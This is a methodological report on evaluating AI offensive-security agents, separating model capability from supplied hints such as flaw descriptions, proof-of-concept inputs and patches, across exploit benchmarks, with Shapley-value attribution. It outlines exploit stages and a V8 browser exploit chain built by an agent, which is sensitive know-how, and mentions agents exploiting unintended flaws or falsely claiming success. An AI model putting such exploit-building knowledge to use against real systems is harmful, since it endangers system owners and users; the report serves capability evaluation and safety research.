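# Separating model capability from provided hints in evaluations of offensive-security agents

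## Exploit construction, hints and the two meanings of uplift

An offensive-security agent is a language model with tools that let it read code, run programs and attack a target computer. Researchers test these agents by asking them to build exploits. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability (a flaw that weakens a program's security) to do something an attacker wants, such as running commands without permission. Testers usually also give the agent a description of the flaw, the code that fixed it, or an input that makes the program crash, so when the agent succeeds, both the model and this material have contributed. It matters how much each contributed because AI companies use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and defenders can use them to judge which flaws are dangerous.

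Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) describe one success in detail in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of exploit-building tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working through the company's command-line coding tool, Codex CLI, targeted V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It received a brief description of a flaw and five lines of JavaScript that triggered it. It successfully retrieved the "flag", a secret string it could reach only by running code with privileges it had not been given.

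The agent built most of the exploit itself. The five lines crashed only a debug build, a version of the program with extra internal checks for developers, and produced a harmless error on the ordinary release build. The agent confirmed this, worked out which property of the input mattered, and wrote a variant that made the release build read memory out of bounds. It extended that small read until it could read any memory in the process, then diverted the program into running the helper that prints the flag.

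But the agent did not have to find the flaw or establish that it was real. It also had the source code and the compiled program. Wang and colleagues had switched off several defences that browsers normally run with, and when they switched them back on, GPT-5.4 no longer reached code execution. Memory of the bug probably does not explain the success, because Google's automated bug-finder reported it in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. One run cannot show how much of the success came from the five lines. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same flaw several times without them and counting the successes.

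### The stages of exploit work

Exploit work has roughly four stages. First, the attacker finds a flaw. Second, they trigger it by constructing an input that makes the program execute the faulty code with some visible effect, often a crash. An input or program that does this is called a proof of concept (PoC), though some papers, including *ExploitGym*, call it a proof of vulnerability. Third, they turn the trigger into an exploit primitive, a limited but controlled effect such as reading or writing memory at a location they choose. Finally, they combine primitives until they control the program or the machine.

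An attacker who can crash a program is still far from having a primitive, which requires control over what goes wrong. Modern systems include defences that make this control harder to gain. Address randomisation, for instance, loads code and data at unpredictable positions, so an attacker who can write to memory may still not know where to write.

The stages also don't always happen in the order listed. GPT-5.4 started with a nominally finished second stage, but had to redo it because the trigger was useless on the target build.

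*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the same path into 16 separately checked capabilities on five tiers: reaching the flawed code, triggering the bug, gaining primitives inside the engine's own protective boundary, gaining primitives beyond it, and taking control. Lee and Brumley argue that the single pass-or-fail result of earlier tests hides where an agent stopped. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests only the steps up to gaining a primitive, on Linux and Windows kernels (the kernel is the privileged core of an operating system). In the Windows tasks, the agent must write a value to an address, both chosen by the testers, and gets no credit for just crashing the machine.

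### Kinds of hint and what each one saves

In this report, a hint is any task-specific information the agent receives beyond the target and the goal, at the start or during the run. Hints that come as documents or files are called reference material. In the V8 case, the program was the target, retrieving the flag was the goal, and the description and the five lines were hints.

Different hints shorten different stages:

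| Hint | What the agent learns | Stage it mainly shortens | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Which file, function or component to examine | Finding | The cause, the trigger and the exploit |
| Description | The type of mistake, often its place and effect | Finding, and part of triggering | A working trigger and the exploit |
| Patch diff (the lines changed to fix the flaw) | Usually the exact place and cause | Finding, and reaching the flawed code | A working trigger and the exploit |
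| Crash log | Where the program failed and on what operation | Understanding the trigger | Control over the failure |
| PoC | An input that sets off the flaw | Finding and triggering | Primitives and control |
| Exploit for another version | A complete route on a different build | All four, in outline | Adapting it to this build |
| Step-by-step plan | Which intermediate goals to pursue, and in what order | Primitives and control | Carrying out each step |

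These are only tendencies. A good description can help an agent more than a bad PoC, and "description provided" may mean one sentence or a page of root-cause analysis.

Hints about where to look in the code may help a model more than they seem to. At Anthropic, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and it produced an exploit that works only in a test environment. According to ThreatCluster's repost of their account, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, they ran the test around 350 times and varied the hints about which pieces of code to look at, to give the model its best chance. This is a sensible way to look for the upper limit of the model's ability, but a poor way to learn how often it would have picked the right code unaided, because the testers did some of the picking.

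The description an agent receives can include more than an account of the bug. *PoC-Gym* (2026) gives the agent the public catalogue entry for the particular bug and a second entry for its general class of weakness. It also provides guidance, written by another language model, on what outcome would count as success and how to check for it, for example by confirming that a certain file exists afterwards. This guidance is on the border between a hint and a statement of the goal. Stating the outcome precisely spares the agent from working out what the flaw permits, so I would count that part as a hint whenever a comparable test leaves it out.

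Lee and Brumley supply the patch diff but no PoC. They write that reaching the flawed code is then "mostly a patch-reading exercise", and they treat that tier as a floor rather than a result. Jang and colleagues make a similar observation about the next stage, where a reference PoC makes the trigger easier to find but the agent must still adapt it to produce the effect the testers require.

An exploit for another version of the target sometimes nearly gives away the answer. For the Linux kernel, however, Wang and colleagues point out that a change of version or configuration can alter behaviour so drastically that each build needs its own strategy. How much an existing exploit helps therefore depends on how much the two builds differ, and unless that difference is reported, readers cannot tell whether the task was hard or only required copying.

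### Agent, scaffold, verifier and budget

An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the loop in which the model acts, receives the outcome and acts again. In the V8 case, the scaffold was Codex CLI. Some scaffolds also coach the agent by sending it messages during the run, such as reminders to submit or keep going. A coaching message that contains information about the task is also a hint.

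The verifier is the program or judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Wang and colleagues require the agent to submit the correct flag, then have a second AI agent read the record of the run and judge whether the exploit used the intended flaw. This second check matters for assigning credit because agents sometimes get the flag through a different flaw from the one in the task, in which case the PoC may have contributed little beyond a place to start looking. Jang and colleagues, and Lee and Brumley, use deterministic verifiers, which are fixed programs that plant fresh random values and test whether the agent can read or change them. This prevents errors by a judge and false claims of success by the agent, but checking only the effect does not establish which flaw produced it.

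The budget is how much effort testers allow per attempt. Wang and colleagues allow two hours in their main tests, Jang and colleagues cap the number of tool calls, and Lee and Brumley cap turns. A turn is one round of model thinking plus one tool call. Lee and Brumley argue that a cap on spending penalises models with expensive providers and a cap on time penalises models with slow ones. This is a reasonable objection, but a turn cap favours models that think at great length within each turn.

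When an agent's budget is limited, a hint about one stage can also help with later stages. If a PoC saves an agent an hour of a two-hour run, the agent can spend that hour building primitives, so success at the last stage can rise even though the PoC contains nothing about that stage. With an unlimited budget, the same PoC might make no difference to an agent that would have found the trigger eventually.

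In a one-day task, the agent is told about a known vulnerability and has to exploit it (N-day means the same here). In a zero-day task, it must find the vulnerability itself. The V8 case was a one-day task, as is any test that starts from a PoC.

### Two quantities called uplift

People use "uplift" to mean both the hint effect and human uplift. The hint effect is the change in an agent's success when testers add a hint and keep the model, scaffold, tasks and budget the same. Human uplift is the gain in what people achieve with an AI system compared with what the same or similar people achieve without it.

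The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the human sense of "uplift" as the usual one in AI evaluation. It advises against using the word as a main label, however, because "uplift" presumes an improvement, and access to AI may leave people no better off, or worse. The paper also records OpenAI's use of the word for changes in performance from one model version to the next. This third meaning is closer to a model effect, the change in success when testers replace the model and hold the hint, scaffold, tasks and budget fixed.

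The hint effect and human uplift can differ widely. Suppose an agent attempts 20 vulnerabilities. It exploits 2 when given only the target and the goal, and 12 when also given a crashing input for each, so the hint effect is 50 percentage points. Two groups of experienced exploit developers then get the same 20 crashing inputs, and one group may also use the agent. Both groups exploit 12, because the agent exploits only vulnerabilities that these developers can exploit without it, so human uplift is zero.

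The hint effect can also be zero when the uplift to novices is large. A second agent finds flaws well enough to exploit 8 of the 20 with or without the crashing inputs, so its hint effect is zero. Novices who exploit none by themselves exploit 8 when they hand the work to this agent, an uplift of 40 percentage points.

Human uplift depends heavily on who the participants are and what resources the comparison group has. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the advantage AI gives a determined user over open documents, search engines and existing software. A trial that gave a PoC only to the AI group would combine the uplift from the AI and the uplift from the PoC in one number.

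*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at RAND, a research organisation, in which 157 people were set cybersecurity challenges and half were given access to AI models from 2025. Most estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain of attack steps were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Refusals are a further reason not to infer human uplift from an agent's score, because half of the people with access met them, whereas Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with deployment safeguards disabled.

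Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with newer models. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, which shows how quickly a finding about human uplift can become outdated. Because the models were stronger and an agent had replaced the chatbots, the result doesn't show that a single system can be strong alone and useless to people.

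### Who needs which quantity

Developers need to distinguish what a model can do from the help it gives because their safety thresholds mix the two. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes "High" cyber capability as either developing working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assisting complex intrusions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a High model, and also requires safeguards during development for a model at the higher "Critical" level.

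According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can reach Critical by finding and developing zero-day exploits in many hardened systems without human intervention. It can also do so by carrying out novel attacks "given only a high level desired goal", which is close to the definition of a test without hints. A score on one-day tasks is evidence that a model can develop exploits, but little evidence that it can find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI tested its Astra model on *ExploitBench*, where the vulnerabilities are known, but even a high score there would not have been enough. It also had experts assess the model against a hardened browser and operating system, where the model had to discover flaws for itself.

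Defenders who rank known flaws already have the crash report and often the patch, and once a patch is public, attackers can read it too. For these defenders, a test with hints is the realistic one, provided the hints match what an attacker would have. Wang and colleagues cite defenders' need to judge how severe a particular flaw is as one reason for requiring agents to exploit the intended vulnerability. An agent's success is strong evidence that the flaw deserves attention, but a failure is much weaker evidence of safety, because the agent may have refused, misused a tool or run out of time.

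A comparison between models has to hold the hints fixed. If one model exploits 60% of its targets from PoCs and another exploits 45% from descriptions, the gap could come entirely from the PoCs. Even with identical hints, the ranking can depend on which hints are given, because a hint can help one model more than another (an interaction). Suppose one model is good at finding flaws and mediocre at building primitives, and a second has the opposite strengths. The second will probably score higher when both receive a PoC, but may well score lower when neither does.

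## What benchmarks give the agent at the start

The main exploit benchmarks each give the agent different starting material, so a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on another. ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, contains 41 bugs in V8. ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, contains 898 tasks from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. KEX-bench, by Jang and colleagues, contains 45 kernel tasks.

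In two other benchmarks, the agent must find the flaw on its own. For SCONE-bench, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In *FrontierCyber*, a set of challenges from the AI security lab Irregular, agents attack real systems such as phones and databases.

| Benchmark | Description | Patch | PoC | Source code | Verifier documentation | What counts as success |
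|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Yes, with the bug's identifier | Yes | No, but many patches include a test that partly serves as one | Yes | Yes, for each capability | Up to 16 separate capabilities, ending in code execution |
| ExploitGym | Yes | Withheld by default | Yes | Yes | The objective and the environment | A secret flag, reached through the intended flaw |
| KEX-bench | Yes | Yes | In one of two settings | Linux only | The goal, and pass or fail after each submission | One specified exploit primitive |
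| SCONE-bench | No | No | No | Yes | The required profit | A gain of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency |
| FrontierCyber | No | No | No | Depends on the target | The goal | A hidden flag or a specified system state, with partial credit |

### What the labels leave out

Several of these entries don't fit a simple yes or no. ExploitBench officially provides no PoC, but developers who fix a bug often add a test for it, and Lee and Brumley acknowledge that many of the benchmark's patches include a test that triggers a basic capability. They considered removing these tests but decided it was cleaner to keep each patch whole. The agent also gets compiled copies of the vulnerable and fixed programs, so it can run an input on both and compare the results.

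Google keeps the inputs from its automated bug-finder private, so for many V8 bugs Wang and colleagues extracted the test that came with the patch and gave it to the agent as the PoC. For a bug like this, an ExploitGym agent has the test and a description, while an ExploitBench agent may have the test, a description and the patch. ExploitBench can therefore give the agent more information, even though it doesn't provide PoCs.

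ExploitGym also uses "PoC" for quite different things. For ordinary programs, it is usually the input that crashed the program during automated testing. Some flaws were found in other ways, such as code audits, and had no such input, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and checked the results by hand. For some kernel flaws, they started with a complete exploit and, with an agent's help, cut it down until it only triggered the bug. A PoC made this way may keep traces of the original exploit's approach that a randomly generated input would lack.

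Opus 4.6 wrote the PoC inputs for some of the flaws. Wang and colleagues kept only the flaws for which they obtained a valid PoC, so Opus 4.6 has already triggered every flaw in that group at least once. This does little harm while all agents receive the PoC. But if someone withheld it, Opus 4.6, which is also one of the models under test, would have an unfair advantage on those tasks.

Agents did better on V8 bugs that people had reported than on bugs from Google's automated system. Wang and colleagues attribute this to severity, since people tend to report bugs with a clear impact. That is plausible, but the PoCs also differed. The human-reported bugs came with the reporters' attachments, while the others came with tests from the patches. The published results can't separate the effect of severity from the effect of the PoCs.

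Accounts of the instructions also differ. According to Wang and colleagues, all agents received the same prompt except Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, which had an additional instruction file. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe the same benchmark for Anthropic, which ran the Mythos Preview trials. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, they say that all models had identical prompts. Neither account includes the file's text, so readers can't tell whether it contained a hint.

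In KEX-bench, "patch provided" means different things on Linux and Windows. On Linux, the agent can search the kernel's source code. On Windows, it has no source code, so it uses a decompiler to reconstruct approximate code from the vulnerable and patched versions of compiled drivers. Changes in compiled code are usually harder to interpret than changes in source code, so the patch is probably a weaker hint on Windows.

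Jang and colleagues write that agents receive no hidden hints and that they did not tune prompts for individual tasks. But their prompts do contain a plan. The Windows prompt tells the agent to examine the patched functions, produce a crash, and then develop the required write to kernel memory. Because every Windows task uses the same plan, it is more part of the scaffold than a hint, but it still leaves the agent with less to plan.

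SCONE-bench's choice of targets gives the agent a hint that is not in the prompt. Xiao and colleagues supply source code and data such as token balances, and tell the agent to find a flaw and write a script that profits from it, without describing the flaw. But attackers exploited every one of these contracts between 2020 and 2025, and the researchers used three language models to work out which contract addresses contained the flaw. The agent therefore starts at the right address, on a contract that can be exploited.

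The choice of targets probably matters for V8 too. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs in ExploitBench (44%) with V8's defences on, but on only 38 of the 185 V8 bugs in ExploitGym (21%) with the main defences off, which should be the easier setting. Having the patch may have helped on ExploitBench, but that result is also the best of three runs, while ExploitGym's comes from single runs. The bugs also differ. Cheng and colleagues say ExploitBench's bugs come from a tracker of V8 exploits, whereas Wang and colleagues warn that some of ExploitGym's may not be exploitable at all.

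### Withholding, crediting and switching hints

Wang and colleagues withhold the patch by default to simulate realistic conditions. Whether this is realistic depends on the attacker, so neither ExploitGym's default nor ExploitBench's is neutral. Some attackers have a crashing input for an unfixed bug, which gives them a PoC but no patch, as in ExploitGym. Others study a newly published fix and have the patch but often no PoC, as in ExploitBench.

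Withholding an item also works only if the agent can't get it elsewhere. Every flaw in ExploitGym has a public patch, so Wang and colleagues route the agent's internet traffic through a filter that allows only software installation and the tools for building V8. Jang and colleagues disable web search. Neither precaution removes what a model learned in training.

Testers also have to decide how to score steps that the hints have largely completed. ExploitGym gives the agent an input that triggers the flaw, so it scores only what the agent does beyond crashing the program. Lee and Brumley record whether the agent reached the patched code, but they treat this as a minimum and base their main findings on later steps. Both approaches avoid crediting the model with progress that came from the hints.

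Wang and colleagues let testers include or withhold the description, the PoC and the patch independently, which gives eight combinations. Their stated purpose is to measure how performance changes as the agent receives less guidance, which is the hint effect.

The benchmark allows the supplied information to be varied, but none of the experiments in the May 2026 preprint, including its appendices, do this. They vary only the model, the defences, the time limit and the provider's safety filters. Mythos Preview's 157 successes and GPT-5.5's 120 therefore all come from one setting, in which the agent gets a description and a PoC but not the patch, and readers cannot tell how many would remain without the PoC. Jang and colleagues did test the effect of adding a PoC to an otherwise unchanged set of hints, and agents solved more tasks with it.

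Cost may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 costs an average of $34.55 per task, so another pass over all 898 tasks would cost about $31,000. They also limited a test of longer runs to two models because of expense. Running a random sample of 100 tasks without the PoC would cost roughly a tenth as much as a full pass, if the runs were about as long, and would give a usable estimate for a model that succeeds as often as GPT-5.5. For a model like Opus 4.6, which solved only 15 of the 898 tasks, a sample of 100 would contain one or two successes even with the PoC, which is too few to detect a drop when the PoC is removed.

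### The 16 flags of ExploitBench

Testers can use ExploitBench's 16 capabilities to separate what the agent did from what it was given. Lee and Brumley call each capability a flag (in ExploitGym, a flag is a secret string) and group them into five tiers, numbered from 5 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The counts below are from runs without coaching, and a bug counts for a tier if the agent earned at least one of that tier's flags in three runs.

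| Tier | Flags | What the agent must show | Bugs reached by the eight public models | Bugs reached by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, coverage | 2 | Its input runs the patched function and the patched lines | 38 to 41 | 41 |
| 4, triggering | 3 | The vulnerable program crashes, reports a memory error or exits differently from the fixed one | 5 to 27 | 37 |
| 3, engine primitives | 4 | Controlled effects inside V8's protected memory area | 0 to 16 | 35 |
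| 2, general primitives | 5 | Controlled effects or leaked addresses beyond that area | 0 to 2 | 21 |
| 1, control | 2 | Redirected execution, then code of the agent's choosing | 0 or 1 | 18 |

The models differ little in coverage, because all of them can read a patch. They differ more in whether they can trigger the bug. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the patched code on 40 bugs but triggered only 5, even though some of the patches contained a test to start from. By the third tier, the agent has to work out what neither the description nor the patch normally provides.

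If only code execution counted, all eight public models would have scored 0 out of 41 in these runs. The tiers separate Haiku 4.5, which built no primitives, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which built engine primitives on 16 bugs but nothing beyond them. Lee and Brumley also found that failed runs stopped with very different amounts of budget left, which suggests that most agents ran out of approaches to try before they ran out of turns.

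The order of the tiers is only approximate. Bugs in V8's optimising compiler often make it generate wrong code without crashing, so the triggering checks can miss them. In one of Mythos Preview's successful runs, the agent earned engine-primitive flags before the flag for a crash. So a missing flag at the triggering tier is weak evidence that the agent failed to trigger the bug.

Scoring this finely also requires giving the agent more information. The prompt lists the capabilities under test and explains the grader's function for each, and the agent can submit an attempt at any time to learn which flags it has earned. Lee and Brumley limit this feedback to a yes or no per flag. Even so, the list is close to an outline of the intermediate goals, which an attacker working alone would have to come up with.

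Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the average share of flags that each model earns. Two of the 16 flags are for coverage, so an agent that reached the patched lines in every run and achieved nothing else would score 12.5%. This barely affects comparisons between models, since almost all of them get those two flags, but it means the average overstates their ability to construct exploits.

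### Supplying the flaw or supplying nothing

The main argument for supplying the flaw is control. Every agent works on the same bug from the same files, so a gap between two models can't arise because one happened to find an easier bug. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for counting only exploits of the intended flaw. The agent also spends its whole budget on building the exploit, and testers know roughly which step it failed at. Finer scoring also depends on supplying the flaw, because the checks in ExploitBench's two lowest tiers require a list of the lines the fix changed and a patched program for comparison.

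When testers supply the flaw, they make a choice that an attacker would normally make by looking for whichever flaw is easiest to use. Some agents in ExploitGym looked for the easiest flaw themselves and got no credit for it. Public flaws also tend to have public write-ups. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, a report on FrontierCyber, points out that a strong score can come partly from a model repeating something it has read.

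Irregular argues for the opposite design. It says that tests with known solutions are repeatable but limited to exploit paths that somebody has planted or documented. Searching for flaws in the wild involves real systems but makes models hard to compare. In FrontierCyber, every run starts from the same configuration of a real system and has the same objective, but the agent chooses its own route. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no indication of where to look. A success therefore covers the whole attack, including the choice of flaw, which a test cannot measure if the agent is told which flaw to exploit.

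A failure is much harder to interpret than a success. The agent may have found nothing, found a flaw but failed to exploit it, or faced a system with no usable flaw. Xiao and colleagues had this problem when they tested two agents outside their benchmark, on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. In one run per contract, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each exploited two contracts. The researchers say the other attempts failed because the contract had no profitable flaw or because the exploit was beyond the agent, but they do not know how many failures had each cause.

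For comparison, the best three models together had exploited 56% of the benchmark contracts that attackers hit after the models' training data ended. Most of the 2,849 contracts probably had nothing to exploit, so the drop from 56% to less than 0.1% doesn't measure the value of knowing that a target is vulnerable. The cost of searching is easier to establish. GPT-5 cost an average of $1.22 per contract but $1,738 per vulnerable contract it identified. An attacker who already knew which contracts were vulnerable would save most of the $1,738.

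Irregular has to estimate difficulty before any model runs, because nobody knows how hard an unsolved target is. According to Help Net Security, its scores take into account the programming language, how much of the code the agent can see, how many people have already examined the system, how often bugs have turned up there, how many steps an attack needs and how strong the defences are. Irregular then places each challenge in one of four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite) and later compares its estimates with the models' results. This comparison is somewhat circular, because if no model solves a "Medium" challenge, the estimate may be too low or the models may be weaker than expected, and that result alone doesn't show which. Irregular therefore judges capability across the whole set.

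Irregular places tripwires in each system to recover some of the information lost when an agent fails. One is an app with a unique name, installed on a phone. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has very likely got past the browser's limits. This is good evidence of progress late in an attack, but it doesn't help with an agent that examined the right code and misjudged it, since that agent never gets far enough to see the name. For the earlier steps, Irregular relies on human experts and a scoring agent that reads the transcripts, which reintroduces the judgement that Lee and Brumley's automatic checks were meant to remove.

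A zero-day task can become a one-day task once someone publishes a bug in one of the target systems, even if the prompt stays the same. Irregular ties every evaluation to a dated snapshot of the systems, goals and scoring rules, and treats scores as comparable only within the same snapshot at the same moment. A developer who tested one model in June and another in September would have to retest the first to compare them. Even then, the newer model's training data might describe a bug that was published too late to appear in the older model's.

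Success without hints is much stronger evidence that a model can attack on its own, while failure despite hints reveals much more about what it can't do. Testing a model both ways on the same target would provide both kinds of evidence. Irregular already has part of this setup. Its software targets include the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg, and besides the open challenges, it has specific vulnerable versions for testing whether a model can turn a known bug into an exploit. If an agent fails the open challenge but succeeds once it knows the bug, the obstacle was probably finding the bug, provided the two versions are equally hard to exploit. Help Net Security reports that models solved some challenges outright and found new bugs in several live systems, but gives no success rates for either kind of task.

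## How to divide success between model and hint

If testers run one model on the same tasks with and without a hint, they get two success rates. Running a second model gives them four, which is enough to define the effect of each change. Write s(m,h) for the success rate of model m under hint condition h, where h is 1 if the agent gets the hint and 0 if it doesn't. The scaffold, tasks and budget stay the same throughout. For a weaker model A and a stronger model B:

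- The hint effect for model m is s(m,1) − s(m,0).
- The model effect under hint condition h is s(B,h) − s(A,h).
- The interaction is [s(B,1) − s(B,0)] − [s(A,1) − s(A,0)].

There are two hint effects, one for each model, and two model effects, one for each hint condition. The interaction is the difference between the two hint effects. Rearranging its four terms shows that it also equals the difference between the two model effects, so a hint that helps the stronger model more also widens that model's lead. If the interaction is zero, the hint adds the same amount to both models.

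Statisticians call this a factorial design. *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta and colleagues, 2012) defines its effects through potential outcomes. Each task has an outcome under every combination of model and hint, whether or not anyone observes it, and an effect is a comparison between those outcomes on the same tasks. Agent testers can run the same task under all four conditions by resetting the target and starting the model afresh, whereas researchers in a drug trial usually see only one outcome per patient. Each run is still only a sample, since an agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time.

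The definitions rest on two assumptions, which *On finite-population Bayesian inferences for $2^K$ factorial designs with binary outcomes* (2018) states for experiments with yes-or-no results. First, each treatment has only one version, so in an agent test every model must get the same PoC for a given task. Second, units don't affect each other. An agent would violate this if it kept notes from its run with the PoC and then attempted the task without it.

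### Four counts from KEX-bench

Jang and colleagues ran KEX-bench's 25 Linux tasks with and without a PoC, once per task in each condition. Three of the models ran in the same scaffold, Claude Code:

| Model | Solved without PoC | Solved with PoC | Hint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 19 | 12 |
| Opus 4.6 | 14 | 23 | 9 |

The counts of solved tasks come from Jang and colleagues. The hint effects and all the splits, ratios and expected counts below are calculated here from those published counts.

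The hint effect is 0 tasks for Haiku and 9 for Opus. The model effect is 14 tasks without the PoC and 23 with it. The difference within either pair is the interaction, which is 9 tasks, or 36 percentage points. Some statisticians halve this difference, as the 2018 paper on yes-or-no results does, and would report 4.5 tasks.

Both conditions include a description and the patch, so the hint effect here is only what a PoC adds to those two. Crediting Opus's 14 successes to "the model" therefore includes any help it got from the description and patch.

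### Why there is no single percentage

Suppose someone asks how much of Opus's result came from the PoC. Haiku without a PoC solved 0 tasks and Opus with one solved 23, so two changes together account for 23 tasks. One way to divide the credit is to make the changes one at a time and record how much the count rises at each step. The answer depends on which change comes first:

| Order | Credit to the model | Credit to the PoC | PoC's share |
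|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, then PoC | 14 | 9 | 39% |
| PoC first, then model | 23 | 0 | 0% |
| Average of the two orders | 18.5 | 4.5 | 20% |

Both orders are valid, but they measure the PoC's effect on different models. Adding the model first measures the effect on Opus, which gains 9 tasks, while adding the PoC first measures it on Haiku, which gains none. The two orders agree only when both models gain equally from the hint, meaning the interaction is zero.

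Of the 23 tasks, 14 come from the model change alone, none from the PoC alone, and 9 only from both changes together. The three calculations differ only in how they credit those 9. The first order credits them all to the PoC, the second credits them all to the model, and the average splits them equally.

Measuring what is lost without the model or the hint doesn't show how to divide the success between them either. Without the PoC, Opus's 23 successes fall by a net 9, or 39%. Replacing Opus with Haiku removes all 23, or 100%. The two losses add up to 139% because the 9 tasks count towards both.

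The relevant number often depends on the practical question. For someone who already has Opus and wants to know what a PoC would add, it is 9. For an attacker who has PoCs and is considering moving from Haiku to Opus, it is 23. A developer worried about attackers who have the patch but no PoC needs only Opus's 14 successes out of 25, without dividing them between model and hint.

### The Shapley value

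The average in the last row of the table is the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, as a way to evaluate each player's position in a game where players can cooperate. His later paper for economists, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Players join the coalition one by one, and each gets credit for how much the total rises when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining.

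Here the "players" are changes. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses the same construction to explain why two runs of a bank's forecasting system disagree. A player joins when the analyst switches one input from its old value to its new one. Switching Haiku to Opus is one such change, and switching the PoC from withheld to supplied is another. With two changes there are two orders, and the formulas are short:

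- PoC's credit = ½[s(A,1) − s(A,0)] + ½[s(B,1) − s(B,0)]
- Model's credit = ½[s(B,0) − s(A,0)] + ½[s(B,1) − s(A,1)]

The PoC's credit is the average of the two hint effects, 0 and 9, and the model's credit is the average of the two model effects, 14 and 23. In a two-by-two factorial design, statisticians call these averages the main effects.

Shapley showed that three axioms leave only one way to divide the total. Later works, such as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), often list four. The first of these is that the credits must add up to the total, as 18.5 and 4.5 do. The second is that a change that makes no difference in any combination gets no credit. The third is that two changes that make the same difference in every combination get equal credit.

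The fourth axiom is linearity, which implies that credits for separate groups of tasks add up. The PoC's credit is 1 task on the tasks that require leaking a kernel address, 1 on those that require redirecting execution, 1.5 on those that require reading a chosen heap object and 1 on those that require overwriting one, which again adds up to 4.5.

The number of combinations to test doubles with each added change, so testers need all eight to divide credit among a description, a PoC and a patch. Each item's Shapley value is a weighted average of four gains. The gain from providing the item alone has a weight of one third, the gain from adding it to each of the other two items separately has a weight of one sixth, and the gain from adding it to both has a weight of one third. The main effect weights the four gains equally, so it can differ from the Shapley value, and the three main effects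 need not add up to the total gain.

ExploitGym's three optional items make this design possible, but running all eight combinations with GPT-5.5 would cost roughly $250,000, at about $31,000 per pass and assuming that runs cost the same with fewer hints. Every further item doubles the number of combinations. Testers can save money by running only some of the combinations, which is called a fractional factorial design, but then they can't tell certain effects and interactions apart. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) analyses such designs.

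### What the Shapley split takes for granted

The first assumption is that every order deserves equal weight. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which attributes changes in data to changes in the processes behind them, presents averaging as a way to avoid picking one order arbitrarily, but equal weighting is also a choice. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* describes a wider family of methods that differ only in the probability they give each order. If the model-first order has weight w, the PoC's credit in the Haiku and Opus example is 9w tasks, which can be anything from 0 to 9. The Shapley value sets w to one half because nothing in the setup favours either order. When something does favour one, as with an attacker who already holds PoCs, the equal average is not the relevant figure.

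The starting point matters even more. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) divides the gap between forecast and actual credit losses among the models that produced the forecast. It has a natural starting point, namely what really happened. An agent has no equivalent, because it can't run without a model, so testers need a reference model and the result depends on which one they pick:

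| Change | Total gain | Model's credit | PoC's credit | PoC's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 without PoC to Opus 4.6 with PoC | 23 | 18.5 | 4.5 | 20% |
| Sonnet 4.6 without PoC to Opus 4.6 with PoC | 16 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 66% |

Both rows use Opus and the same tasks and PoCs. The PoC's share more than triples when the reference model changes from Haiku to Sonnet, because Sonnet is a much better model, which leaves less for the change of model to explain, and because Sonnet can use a PoC while Haiku can't. The interaction also changes sign, from plus 9 to minus 3. A company could therefore use the Shapley value correctly and still make its model look responsible for less of a result by choosing a strong reference model, or for more by choosing a weak one.

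Biologists have had a similar argument about dividing the variation in a trait between genes and environment. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the geneticist Richard Lewontin's objection that the division depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population sampled. A figure from one population may therefore not hold in another. Likewise, the division of an agent's success between model and hint depends on which models and hint conditions the testers included.

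The Shapley value also hides whether the model and the hint replace each other or depend on each other. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which divides an investment strategy's returns among its parts, includes an example in which either of two features alone gives the full performance, and each gets half the credit. Suppose that on 20 tasks the weaker model solves nothing alone but all 20 with a PoC, while the stronger model solves all 20 either way. The model and the PoC get 10 each. They also get 10 each if only the stronger model with a PoC solves anything, and it solves all 20. Without the PoC, the stronger model solves every task in the first case and none in the second, which is about the largest difference a safety test could find. The interaction is minus 20 in the first case and plus 20 in the second, so it should always be reported with a Shapley split.

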